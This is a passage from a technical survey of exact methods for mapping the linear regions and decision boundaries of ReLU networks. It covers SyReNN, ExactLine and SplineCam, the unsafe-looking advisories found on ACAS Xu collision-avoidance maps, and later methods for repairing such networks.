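The corners are $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(2,2)$ and $(0,2)$. The sum for $h_1$ is $x_1-1$, which equals $-1$, $1$, $1$ and $-1$ at these corners. It changes sign at the midpoints of the bottom and top edges, so the cut runs from $(1,0)$ to $(1,2)$. In each half, the sum for $h_2$ is $-1$ at the bottom and $1$ at the top, so we cut both halves at $x_2=1$. This leaves four squares of side 1, and no unit changes sign inside any of them.

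| Linear region | Units that are on | Score of class 1 | Where class 1 wins | Area of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | None | $0$ | Nowhere | 0 |
| Lower right | $h_1$ | $x_1-1$ | $x_1>1.5$ | 0.5 |
| Upper left | $h_2$ | $x_2-1$ | $x_2>1.5$ | 0.5 |
| Upper right | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $x_1+x_2-2$ | $x_1+x_2>2.5$ | 0.875 |

The boundary runs vertically from $(1.5,0)$ to $(1.5,1)$, diagonally to $(1,1.5)$, and then horizontally to $(0,1.5)$. It bends only where it passes from one linear region into another. In the upper right square, class 2 occupies a triangle with two sides of length 0.5 and an area of 0.125, leaving 0.875 for class 1. In total, class 1 covers 1.875 of the full square's area of 4, and class 2 covers 2.125.

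Deeper layers work in the same way. Suppose the network had another hidden layer containing the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-0.5)$. This unit would switch along the same bent line as the boundary. The bends cause no difficulty because SyReNN treats the four small squares separately and the line is straight inside each one. Three of the squares would split, leaving seven pieces.

The pieces also make some proofs easy. If a specification requires every output from the slice to lie in a convex set, Sotoudeh and colleagues need only check the corners of the pieces. The four squares have nine distinct corners, and evaluating the original network at these corners proves that the score of class 1 never exceeds 2 on the square.

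### Why two dimensions keep the computation fast

A computer can store a polytope as a list of corners or as a list of linear inequalities. Applying a layer's weights to the corners is a matrix multiplication, while applying them to the inequalities generally means eliminating variables, which can be extremely slow. Cutting a polytope stored as inequalities only adds one more inequality, but the program must then solve an optimisation problem to check whether the resulting piece is empty.

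Sotoudeh and colleagues compared the speed of inequality-based and corner-based methods on an ACAS Xu network. An off-the-shelf program that uses inequalities took more than 0.1 seconds to push a single polygon through the first layer. At that rate, the roughly 30,000 linear regions on a slice would take almost an hour. SyReNN, which stores corners, processed the whole slice in about 0.1 seconds.

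Cutting a polytope stored as corners is usually the hard part, but it is easy in two dimensions. When the corners are in order, each neighbouring pair forms an edge, so the program can find the two edges that cross the cut by going once round the polygon. A three-dimensional solid also has faces, and a list of corners does not directly show which corners belong to which face. The 2023 edition of the SyReNN paper gives a general algorithm that cuts a solid by cutting its faces, and cuts the faces by cutting their edges. The algorithm is correct in any number of dimensions, but Sotoudeh and colleagues found in their experiments that keeping track of all the faces was too computationally demanding in higher dimensions.

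The number of pieces also grows with the dimension. In the plane, $n$ lines make at most

$$1+n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pieces, which is 1,276 for the 50 units in one ACAS Xu layer. The corresponding limit for 50 flat cuts through a five-dimensional space is 2,369,936. A slice through a large space therefore meets only a small share of the linear regions, and SyReNN never computes the others.

### The exponential worst case

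Even in two dimensions, the worst-case running time is exponential, because each layer may cut up every piece that the previous layer left. If each of six layers of 50 units cut every piece into the maximum of 1,276, there would be $1276^6$ pieces, or about $4\times10^{18}$.

Networks with exponentially many pieces do exist. The function

$$T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at $x=1$. If we feed its output into a second copy of $T$, the result rises and falls twice. Each further copy doubles the number of straight pieces, so 20 copies, with only 40 hidden units between them, give more than a million. No program can list all those pieces without spending time on each.

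Trained networks seem to have far fewer linear regions than the limit. The slice of ACAS Xu that Sotoudeh and colleagues call "head-on, slow" has 33,200. They also cite Hanin and Rolnick's theoretical result that the expected number of regions in a randomly initialised network grows only polynomially with the number of units. Training could undo that, so the better evidence is that SyReNN finished quickly on the trained networks in its published tests.

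### How long an ACAS Xu slice takes

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their exact method with DeepPoly, an approximate method from verification research. DeepPoly bounds each score from below and above with affine functions over a set of inputs. Wherever the lower bound on one score exceeds the upper bounds on all the others, the class is certain. Elsewhere the bounds do not determine the class, and the map stays blank.

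DeepPoly's bounds are loose over a large area, so it could not determine the class of any input of interest when applied to the whole slice at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead divided the slice into a grid and ran DeepPoly on each cell. The table gives the times for the head-on, slow slice in two editions of the work.

| Method | 2019 paper | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| SyReNN (exact) | 10.9 s | 0.09 s |
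| DeepPoly, 25 by 25 cells | 9.1 s | 26.7 s |
| DeepPoly, 55 by 55 cells | 43.2 s | 127.9 s |
| DeepPoly, 100 by 100 cells | 141.3 s | 421.7 s |

The other seven slices in the comparison, with different headings and speeds, gave similar results. They contained between 30,769 and 38,965 linear regions, and SyReNN took 10.2 to 13 seconds in the 2019 paper and 0.09 to 0.12 seconds in the 2023 edition. A 2021 edition, also by Sotoudeh and colleagues, repeated the 2019 times.

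Times from different editions are not directly comparable. The 2019 tests ran on an Amazon server limited to 16 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, while the 2023 tests used a 32-core machine with 128 GB. DeepPoly took about three times as long in 2023 on every grid, whereas SyReNN ran about 120 times faster. A faster machine is unlikely to explain both changes, so much of SyReNN's speedup probably came from its software.

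In the 2019 paper, the coarsest DeepPoly grid was slightly faster than the exact method, but it left most of the interesting part of the slice blank. Even the finest grid gave an imprecise boundary. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because DeepPoly was built for yes-or-no questions about small sets of inputs with many dimensions.

Their paper also states DeepPoly's test for a class too loosely. As written, an input passes if the class has both the highest lower bound and the highest upper bound. Suppose the first class's score lies between 1 and 4 and the second's between 0 and 3. The first class passes, but the true scores could be 1 and 3, in which case the network would choose the second. A coloured area is a guarantee only under the stricter test, which requires the class's lower bound to exceed the upper bound of every other class.

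### What random sampling can miss

The simplest alternative is to run the network at many points and colour them in. Suppose that a suspect region covers 0.1 per cent of the slice and that we choose 1,000 points independently and uniformly at random. Each point misses the region with probability 0.999, so the probability that they all miss it is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

If a region covers 0.1 per cent of a square, it takes about 4,600 random points to bring the chance of missing it below 1 per cent. An evenly spaced grid can miss a thin region of the same area even with many more points. For example, a straight strip from one side of the square to the other can fit between the rows of a 900-by-900 grid and contain none of its 810,000 points.

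Sampling is still a reasonable way to look for regions of a known size. A million random points would almost certainly hit a region that covers 0.1 per cent of a slice, and a small network can classify that many points quickly. But nobody knows in advance how small the smallest important region is. If it covers 0.001 per cent of the slice, 100,000 random points have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Computing an exact map doesn't require guessing the size, though a person may still overlook a tiny region in the finished picture.

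### ExactLine

SyReNN developed from ExactLine, a one-dimensional method that Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). ExactLine takes a straight line between two inputs and finds every point where the network changes from one affine function to another.

Their illustration is an invented network that assesses loans. It takes a person's age $a$ and income $m$ in thousands of dollars, and returns an approval score and an extra premium:

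$$\text{approval}=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1.7a+m+3),\qquad \text{premium}=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1.3m+3).$$

Suppose someone earns \$30,000 at age 20 and expects to earn \$50,000 at age 30, with a steady rise in between. The sum inside the approval score goes from $-1$ to $2$, so it crosses zero a third of the way along. The sum inside the premium goes from $4$ to $-2$ and crosses zero two thirds of the way along. The approval score is zero until the person is about 23.3, and the premium is zero from about 26.7 onwards. Between those ages both are positive. The network's values at these two crossing points and the two ends determine its behaviour on the entire line.

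For several layers, ExactLine finds the crossings in one layer and then treats each segment separately in the next, as SyReNN does with polygons. With $l$ ReLU layers of $d$ units each, the number of segments grows at most in proportion to $d^l$, which is polynomial in the width for a fixed depth but exponential in the depth. In practice, most units stay on or stay off along the whole line, and ExactLine often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

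On one line through the input space of an ACAS Xu network, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice that a sampled plot of the same line had missed. Sotoudeh and Thakur also drew a grid of lines across a slice. The grid covers infinitely many points but can still miss a small region between its lines. SyReNN avoids this by analysing the whole area.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also used ExactLine to measure the sampling error in integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input number contributed to a network's output. The method adds up the network's slopes along a line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the actual input. Researchers had approximated this sum from sampled points. The slope is constant on each ExactLine segment, so Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the sum exactly. On three networks that classify small colour photographs, the usual approximation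 had an average relative error of 24 to 45 per cent.

In the same experiment, the exact sums needed between about 2,600 and 14,000 slope calculations on average. A better sampling rule came within 5 per cent of the exact answer with about 90 to 220, excluding outliers that needed more than 1,000. Sampling is good enough when a 5 per cent error in a sum is acceptable, but it is less suitable for finding unsafe decisions, because it might miss a stretch of the line that contains one.

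### SplineCam and larger networks

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the same kind of map, but whereas SyReNN cuts a polygon along one line at a time, SplineCam first collects all the lines within the polygon on which units in a layer switch. It computes every intersection, which turns the polygon into a network of points and edges, and then finds the smallest closed loops, each of which encloses one new piece. SplineCam repeats this inside each piece for the next layer, and the final layer gives the decision boundary.

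The numbers of intersections, edges and loops grow at most in proportion to $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of lines. SplineCam found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds for a single random layer with 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions in VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters. On slices through a smaller network that distinguishes two kinds of cat, it found between 60,455 and 119,895 regions in 5 to 14 minutes.

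Humayun and colleagues describe SplineCam as the first provably exact method for computing a network's geometry over a chosen region, including its decision boundary. However, exact decision boundaries on two-dimensional slices, computed with the SyReNN method, were already published in 2019. SplineCam's contribution is better described as another exact algorithm and demonstrations on much larger image networks.

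SplineCam's theory covers max-pooling, but for those demonstrations Humayun and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers in their VGG networks with averaging or with convolutions that take larger steps. The resulting maps are exact for the altered networks but do not describe a standard VGG network.

The 2023 edition of SyReNN also includes a version for graphics processors, which tests the corners of all the polygons against one unit at a time. Sotoudeh and colleagues tried it on networks that classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in ten classes. In the table, "9 × 200" means nine layers with 200 units in each hidden layer.

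| Network | Linear regions on the slice | Ordinary processor | With graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 7,852 | 0.03 s | 0.07 s |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 460,236 | 5.40 s | 1.76 s |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 665,990 | 78.27 s | 3.70 s |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 200 | 1,523,301 | 25.28 s | 4.70 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 | 295,888 | 19.60 s | 1.92 s |

The graphics processor speeds up the computation on the larger networks and slows it down on the smallest one. The number of regions depends on more than the number of units. The 9 × 200 network for CIFAR-10 has fewer units than the 6 × 500 network but five times as many regions on this slice. Architecture also affects the number of regions. Humayun and colleagues compared a fully connected and a convolutional MNIST network on the same slice and found 318 regions in the first and 8,814 in the second, which had slightly fewer parameters. An engineer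 therefore can't reliably predict from a network's size how much computation its map will need.

Maps can also change abruptly during training. On slices through one cat-recognition network, Humayun and colleagues found that the boundary moved little between the 50th and 100th passes through the training data. By the 150th pass it had shifted suddenly, and on one slice it no longer appeared at all. A map made partway through training may therefore be a poor guide to the deployed network.

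### Rounding and smooth activations

These methods are mathematically exact, but both SyReNN and SplineCam calculate with rounded numbers. SyReNN limits the effect of rounding by storing the corners of each region, since a rounding error then only moves a corner slightly. If it stored regions as inequalities instead, a small error in the direction of a boundary line would grow with distance. Users who need more certainty can run SyReNN with exact fractions or check its results at higher precision.

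Sotoudeh and colleagues considered adding a safety margin around each polygon, but this would give the flat polygon thickness in other dimensions, and their two-dimensional algorithm could not process it. The network also rounds its calculations when it runs, so it may assign an input very close to a boundary to a different class than a mathematically exact map would.

The network must also be piecewise-linear on the slice. Kwiatkowska and Zhang list this restriction for SyReNN, and SplineCam has it as well. It generally rules out smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, although a function that is curved elsewhere can sometimes be linear on a particular slice. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of $\sin^2x_1+\cos^2x_2$, which equals 1 everywhere on the line $x_1=x_2$.

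The usual way round the problem is to change the network. For some motor controllers, Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the hyperbolic tangent with a function that equals $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and is constant outside that range. Humayun and colleagues approximated sine and cosine functions with five line segments per cycle and saw a negligible effect on performance. Two networks with similar average performance can still disagree on some inputs, so an auditor should inspect the version that will run.

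### Inputs off the slice

To see how much can change off a slice, we can add a third input to the square example and give class 1 the score

$$h_1+h_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-1).$$

The map at $x_3=0$ is the one computed above, with class 2 covering an area of 2.125, and the map at $x_3=0.9$ is the same. At $x_3=1.6$ the new unit contributes 0.6, which exceeds the threshold by itself, so class 2 disappears from the square. We could not have predicted this from the maps at 0 and 0.9 alone.

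Humayun and colleagues suggest that one slice might be enough to characterise a network's linear regions near a given input. They computed 20 randomly oriented slices through each of five images. The average region size varied much less between slices than individual region sizes did within a slice. However, the average size is little guide to the classes the network assigns, because two slices with the same average could contain completely different classes.

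More slices cover more of the input space, but people soon run out of time to look at them. Twenty settings each for the intruder's heading and the two speeds would make 8,000 slices per ACAS Xu network, or 360,000 for all 45 networks. At 0.1 seconds each, SyReNN could compute them in about ten hours, but a person who spent ten seconds on each picture would need 1,000 hours. The slices would still leave out the inputs between the chosen settings.

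Higher-dimensional slices would leave fewer gaps but would be harder to draw. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), a survey of research on linear regions, lists an efficient extension of SplineCam to such slices as future work, with possible uses in summary statistics as well as pictures.

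## Unsafe advice found on the map of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Once SyReNN has computed a slice of an ACAS Xu network, a person has to inspect it as a map. The map is a view from above, with one's own aircraft, the ownship, at the origin. Every other point is a possible position of the intruder, and its colour shows the advisory the network would give if the intruder were there. Julian and colleagues draw their plots in the same way, converting distance and angle into ordinary map coordinates.

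A path across the map does not show the sequence of advisories in an encounter. Once the ownship turns, the relative heading changes and the encounter leaves the slice. The previous advisory changes too, so the system switches to a different network, which has its own map.

The map also has a seam directly behind the ownship. The angle input runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, and both values describe an intruder exactly behind. They are opposite extremes of the network's input range, so the colour can jump at the seam even where no two scores tie.

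### Three suspicious features

Sotoudeh and Thakur found most of the advice on their map reasonable. For example, the network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and a strong right turn when the intruder is close on the left. Three features of the map looked wrong to them.

| Feature | What the map shows | What they wanted instead |
|---|---|---|
| Band | Weak left when the intruder is behind and to the left | Weak right |
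| Pockets | Small patches of strong turns inside areas of weak turns | Weak turns throughout |
| Asymmetry | An off-centre boundary between strong left and strong right | A symmetrical boundary |

The band looks wrong to anyone who knows that a left turn takes the ownship towards an intruder on its left. Whether the turn is dangerous also depends on how the intruder is moving. Julian and colleagues give a formula for the time until two aircraft flying straight are closest:

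$$t=-\frac{\rho\cos\theta\,d_x+\rho\sin\theta\,d_y}{d_x^2+d_y^2},\qquad d_x=v_{\text{int}}\cos\psi-v_{\text{own}},\quad d_y=v_{\text{int}}\sin\psi .$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance to the intruder, $\theta$ its angle, $\psi$ its relative heading, and $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ are the two speeds. Suppose the intruder is 10,000 feet away, at 135 degrees to the left, and the ownship flies at 600 feet per second. If the intruder flies the opposite way at the same speed, $t$ is about $-6$ seconds, meaning the aircraft have already passed each other, so a weak left turn is pointless but probably harmless. If the intruder instead flies the same way at 900 feet per second, it will draw level in about 24 seconds, some 7,100 feet to the left. By then a sustained weak left turn would have carried the ownship about 4,200 feet sideways towards it. The same colour at the same point can therefore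 be harmless on one slice and alarming on another, so an auditor has to check the heading and speeds fixed for each slice.

The pockets look wrong because a turn should get stronger as the danger grows, and danger usually changes gradually with position, so an isolated patch of strong turns has no obvious cause. A strong turn in the right direction is more likely to be wasteful than dangerous, but it can have a lasting effect. One of ACAS Xu's score adjustments penalises "clear of conflict" and weak turns after a strong turn, to stop strong alerts from ending too early. A second spent in a pocket might therefore lead to a longer strong turn.

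The case against the asymmetric boundary rests on a mirror argument. If we swap left and right everywhere in an encounter, the right advice should swap as well. Writing $\bar a$ for advisory $a$ with left and right exchanged, the class map should satisfy

$$c(\rho,-\theta,-\psi,v_{\text{own}},v_{\text{int}},\tau,\bar a_{\text{prev}})=\overline{c(\rho,\theta,\psi,v_{\text{own}},v_{\text{int}},\tau,a_{\text{prev}})},$$

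where $\tau$ is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and $a_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous advisory. This equation relates two points that usually lie on different slices. A single slice has to be its own mirror image only if the intruder flies parallel to the ownship, in the same or the opposite direction, and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". If the intruder is crossing from one side, the two halves of the map show different encounters. After a weak right turn, the policy favours further right turns to avoid reversals, as Julian and colleagues' plots show. And if the intruder is exactly ahead, left and right may be equally good, so a boundary slightly off centre need not endanger anyone.

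Sotoudeh and Thakur, who are computer scientists, flagged these features themselves and do not report asking pilots or the designers of ACAS Xu to review them. They are suitably cautious, calling the behaviours "suspicious" and writing that the network "seems" to make unsafe suggestions. The later SyReNN paper by Sotoudeh and colleagues describes the behaviours as "potentially dangerous". Showing that a feature is unsafe requires finding out where it comes from and what it does in flight.

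### Checking the network against the lookup table

The networks approximate a lookup table, so an odd feature may accurately reproduce something in the table. One could check by drawing the same slice from the table and comparing the two pictures. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not report doing this for their three features.

Julian and colleagues made such comparisons for other slices. Their plots of the table and of the large single network look alike, except that the network's edges are smoother. But the network chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02 per cent of the table's 120 million states. That is about 2.4 million states, which could form many pockets.

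The table also contains at least one band that its designers put there deliberately. If the previous advisory was a turn and straight flight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other, the table penalises "clear of conflict" so that the alert doesn't end too soon. On a plot of the "clear of conflict" score, the penalty appears as a dark band stretching away from the ownship. The score is near zero outside the band at long range and $-15$ or lower inside it. The networks reproduced this sharp edge badly, with errors across the whole plot. Julian and colleagues solved the problem by leaving the penalty out of the training data and subtracting it from the network's output afterwards. The penalty may be unrelated to the weak-left band, but a person who saw its effects on a map without knowing the reason for them could easily flag them.

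Some pockets may be too small to check against the table. The table lists scores only at grid points, and ACAS Xu uses the nearest point for anything in between. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) points out that the networks interpolate instead. If a pocket fits between grid points, the designers never computed scores for the exact positions inside it.

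Even a clear disagreement with the table is not necessarily a fault. Julian and colleagues simulated encounters with both systems and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision.

| System | Encounters simulated | Probability of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 0.0001546 |
| Large single network | 1.5 million | 0.0001272 |
| Updated table | 10 million | 0.0001472 |
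| 45 small networks, first version | 10 million | 0.0001846 |
| 45 small networks, final version | 10 million | 0.0001451 |

The large network did better than the table it imitated. The first version of the small networks did worse, and the final version did about as well. If every encounter counts equally, that final difference is roughly 1,451 collisions against 1,472, which is too small to mean much. In one example encounter, the network warned the ownship seven seconds earlier than the table did, and in another it turned the opposite way. It avoided a near collision in both. An auditor who treated the table as the right answer would have flagged both improvements as faults.

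The comparison helps decide what to ask next more than it shows whether the weak-left band is unsafe. If the band is also in the table, the table's designers may know why. If it is only in the network, it is probably an approximation error, and somebody still has to find out whether it can cause a collision.

### One advisory in a longer encounter

ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second. In one second of a weak left turn, an aircraft flying at 600 feet per second changes its heading by 1.5 degrees and moves about 8 feet sideways. How dangerous the band is therefore depends almost entirely on the advisories that follow.

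Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) build this idea into their definitions in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They study VerticalCAS, a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend. An advisory is "safe" if following it for the whole encounter avoids a collision. It is "safeable" if the pilot's aircraft can follow it for one step and still avoid a collision by switching to another advisory. Telling a pilot to climb towards an intruder might be unsafe but safeable, because a strong descent one second later would still prevent the collision.

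They then searched for inputs where the network gave an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one existed. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 (9.4 per cent, though the paper gives 9.14) produced a counterexample. In most of the counterexamples the network advised "clear of conflict", which an auditor looking for strange turns might miss.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole ACAS Xu encounters under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an ownship that obeys every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Their method starts from all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other and works backwards, one second at a time, to find which earlier states and advisories could have led there. It rounds each state to a grid before running the network, so each step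 needs only finitely many runs. When it finds a path that begins outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, it replays the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one collision, a tail chase, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's straight path when the system turned it back into that path. This makes it more plausible that odd advice about an intruder behind the ownship is dangerous. But Bak and Tran do not connect this collision with the band that Sotoudeh and Thakur flagged, and the speeds and headings may be quite different.

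Another collision, at the end of a 159-second encounter, would be very hard to predict from the map. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's angle jumped from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Positive angles are on the left, so the intruder had crossed from just right of the ownship's tail to just left of it. Both turns were away from the side the intruder was on. A person who inspected either point alone might well have approved of the advice, without seeing that it reversed just before the collision. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the angle input a strong candidate for the root cause.

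Odd advice can also be harmless. Bak and Tran proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded version of the system avoids every collision when the ownship's speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Any odd advice shown on maps for those speeds would therefore not lead to a collision in that version, but the proof does not extend to the original networks.

A fault can take much longer to appear than an auditor would guess from single decisions. Sotoudeh and Thakur analysed a network that controls a motor to keep a pendulum upright. Its output is an acceleration, so it is not a classifier, but the same methods of exact analysis apply. The pendulum's position and speed both start between $-0.35$ and $0.35$, and must stay between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ to be safe. Each time step is a piecewise-linear function, so they could compute exactly which states the pendulum can reach after one step,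 use that set to compute the states after two steps, and so on. They found the first violation at step 51, after about 30 minutes of computing. Given one hour, Reluplex got through only two steps, because it had to repeat the earlier work at each step.

A controller can look fine at every step and still fail. For example, a deviation of 0.35 that grows by 0.71 per cent per step first exceeds 0.5 at step 51, but few people would notice a 0.71 per cent change on a map of the controller's decisions.

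Unlike the flags on the ACAS Xu map, the pendulum result needed a stated safe set, because a program cannot detect a violation without one. The choice of set also affects what the result means. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe failure as the pendulum dipping below the horizontal or moving at an unsafe speed. But if the position is in radians, a position of 0.5 is only about 29 degrees from upright, so the pendulum could violate the specification by leaning, long before it fell over.

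### From a flag to a constraint

Suppose an engineer has looked into the weak-left band and wants to remove it. She marks the band as a polygon $X$ on the slice and chooses a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, such as those in which "weak right" has the highest score. The repair must change the weights so that every input in $X$ gives an output in $Y$. She can add more pairs $(X, Y)$ for areas where the advice should stay the same.

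Choosing $Y$ takes more knowledge than flagging the band, because the engineer may be sure that weak left is wrong without knowing which advisory is right. She cannot ask for "anything except weak left", because the method needs $Y$ to be convex and that set is not. Suppose that weak left scores 1.5 in two outputs. In the first, weak right scores 2 and "clear of conflict" scores 0, and in the second those two scores are swapped. Weak left loses in both outputs but wins at their midpoint, where the other two advisories each score 1. She could instead require only that weak right score higher than weak left, but this still lets a third advisory win.

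The polygon contains infinitely many inputs, but ordinary retraining uses finitely many examples, so it could correct every example and still leave part of the band in place. Since the network is affine on each linear region, checking the corners of the regions inside the polygon would be enough if those regions stayed fixed. But changing a weight can change where hidden units switch on and off, which moves the regions, so the old corners are no longer the right points to check.

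Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by giving the network two copies of its weights. Each hidden unit computes one sum $a$ with the *activation weights* and another sum $v$ with the *value weights*, and passes on

$$(a,v)\ \text{ if } a>0,\qquad (0,0)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The activation weights alone decide which units are on, and the network's output comes from the value weights. The two copies start out identical, so the network at first computes the same function as before. The repair changes only the value weights, so the linear regions stay where they were and the network remains affine on each. It is therefore enough to make the outputs at the regions' corners lie in $Y$.

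The valve example from earlier is small enough to repair by hand. Its network is $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the valve opens unless $f(x)$ exceeds $-0.5$. The engineer flagged the interval from $-1$ to $-0.5$, where the valve opens in the cold. Suppose that she adds a number $\delta$ to the value sum of the third unit, which becomes $-x+\delta$. For negative $x$ only this unit is on, so the output is $x-\delta$. The valve stays shut at both ends of the flagged interval if

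$$-1-\delta>-0.5\quad\text{and}\quad -0.5-\delta>-0.5 ,$$

which means that $\delta$ must be below $-0.5$. With $\delta=-0.6$ the output on the cold side is $x+0.6$, and the valve now stays shut from $-1$ up to $0.5$. Nothing changes at zero or above, where the third unit is off. In an ordinary network, the same change would have moved the unit's switching point from $0$ to $-0.6$.

This technique can introduce a jump in the output. The repaired function approaches 0.6 as $x$ rises towards zero, then drops to 0 at $x = 0$. The class is the same on both sides here, but in other networks a jump could create a new decision boundary along the edge of a linear region. The repair also changed the scores for $x$ between $-0.5$ and 0, where the class was already right. That could matter for ACAS Xu, because the system adds up scores from several possible states.

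A slice of ACAS Xu can give more than 30,000 corners to check. Sotoudeh and Thakur kept the calculation manageable by changing one weight at a time. Each corner's requirement then allows an interval of changes to that weight, just as $\delta$ had to be below $-0.5$ in the example. Their program finds the change that lies in the most intervals. It does this for every weight in a chosen layer, keeps the best result and repeats. The number of satisfied requirements never falls, but the program may stop before satisfying all of them.

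### What the repairs changed

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of the three features separately on the slice where they had flagged it. They then checked whether each repair carried over to a second slice, on which both aircraft flew 50 kilometres per hour faster. The table gives the share of requirements the network met.

| Repair | Repaired slice, before | Repaired slice, after | Faster slice, before | Faster slice, after |
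|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 99.6% | 99.994% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Band | 99.6% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Symmetry | 88.5% | 97.0% | 88.9% | 95.6% |

The starting figures are probably high because the pockets and the band are small, and most of the requirements are for the advice to stay the same. The drop in failed requirements is more informative. On the repaired slice, failures fell by about 98 per cent for the pockets, 95 per cent for the band and 74 per cent for the asymmetry. On the faster slice, they fell by only a little over half for the pockets, 60 per cent for the asymmetry and about a third for the band, though rounding makes the figure for the band very uncertain. All these percentages are based on counts of corners of linear regions, so they do not show how much of the flagged area changed colour.

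Changing five weights removed the band from the map of the repaired slice. Each change took 5 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the feature, so an engineer could flag a feature, try a repair and look at the new map within a few minutes.

On the faster slice, the symmetry repair also created a small region of "strong right" inside an area that had been "weak left". This is arguably worse than the off-centre boundary the repair was meant to correct, because the new advice turns the ownship the opposite way from the advice all around it. Sotoudeh and Thakur found the region only because they drew the second slice. Changing a value weight can affect every input for which the relevant units are on, at any heading and speed, and two slices cover very little of that space. The repair also leaves any faults in the other ACAS Xu networks in place.

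### Later methods of repair

Sotoudeh and colleagues describe a successor called provable repair, which adjusts all the value weights of one layer together. Each score at a given corner changes linearly with these weights, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can find the smallest change to the layer that meets every requirement, if one exists. In a test on ACAS Xu, they used it to enforce a written safety specification. The repair took under 22 seconds, did not reduce accuracy on the original data, and corrected 95 per cent of similar errors that it had not targeted. Retraining on the same problem ran for over an hour without finishing, and the retrained network was wrong at 181 points in the sampled repair set, compared with 3 for the original network.

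The guarantee does not always come with better performance elsewhere. Another test involved recognising handwritten digits under any amount of fog. Repairs on 100 images raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 43 to 46 percentage points, depending on the layer repaired. The better of two retraining runs gained 60 points in two seconds and lost no more accuracy on clear digits than one of the repairs did. But retraining gave no guarantee for fog levels between its examples.

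Because a repaired network has two copies of its weights, it may no longer run on software built for ordinary networks. A later repair method keeps the original architecture. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) cites that method as earlier work and measures a controller's safety from a whole region of starting states, which is more relevant to an encounter than the advice at a single point. It also counts repair and verification time together.

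*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a simple method that does not need corners. For each input in the repair set, it bounds the earlier layers' outputs over all the inputs that count as similar. A solver then looks for the smallest change to the last layer that works for everything within those bounds. These bounds are much easier to compute in many dimensions than exact linear regions. But they may include outputs that the earlier layers never produce, so the solver may change the weights more than necessary or miss a repair that exists.

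All these methods restrict the problem in some way, which is reasonable because the general version is harder than finding a single bad input in a fixed network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) analyses that general version, in which a solver must change at most $k$ weights so that every input in one set gives an output in another. When each weight has finitely many allowed values, the paper places the problem in the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$, one level above NP, and conjectures that it is as hard as any problem in that class. The paper also notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and round the result afterwards, so an engineer should verify the rounded network again before relying on the repair.

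Another approach leaves the weights alone and overrides the network where it is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. It compares the network with the lookup table at every grid point and stores the table's entry wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system checks this store first and runs the network only if there is no entry. The best networks matched at least 97 per cent of the table's entries, so the store stays small. An earlier version for ACAS Xu checked whole boxes of inputs, which also covered the inputs between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and with no vertical separation.

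Christensen and colleagues call the result "100% correct", meaning that it agrees with the table at every grid point. The override would remove the weak-left band if the band is an approximation error. If the band is also in the table, the override would preserve it, and would bring it back after an engineer had repaired the network.

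## Computing class regions over the full input space

Each slice of an ACAS Xu network fixes three of the five inputs, so it does not show faults at other headings or speeds. Computing the whole preimage of a class would cover every input. This is possible in principle for any ReLU network, but it takes far too long for all but very small ones. Most research is therefore on approximating the preimage, either with a set that lies inside it or with one that contains it.

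### Working backwards from a class

SyReNN carries a set of inputs forwards through the layers. An exact preimage computation works backwards from the set of outputs in which score $k$ is at least as high as every other score. These comparisons are linear inequalities, so we can write the set as $\{y : Ay\le b\}$, with one row of $A$ for each other class. The computation then goes back one layer at a time, finding all the inputs to each layer that the layer maps into the set found for its outputs.

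For an affine layer $y=Wx+a$, we substitute and rearrange:

$$\{x : AWx\le b-Aa\}.$$

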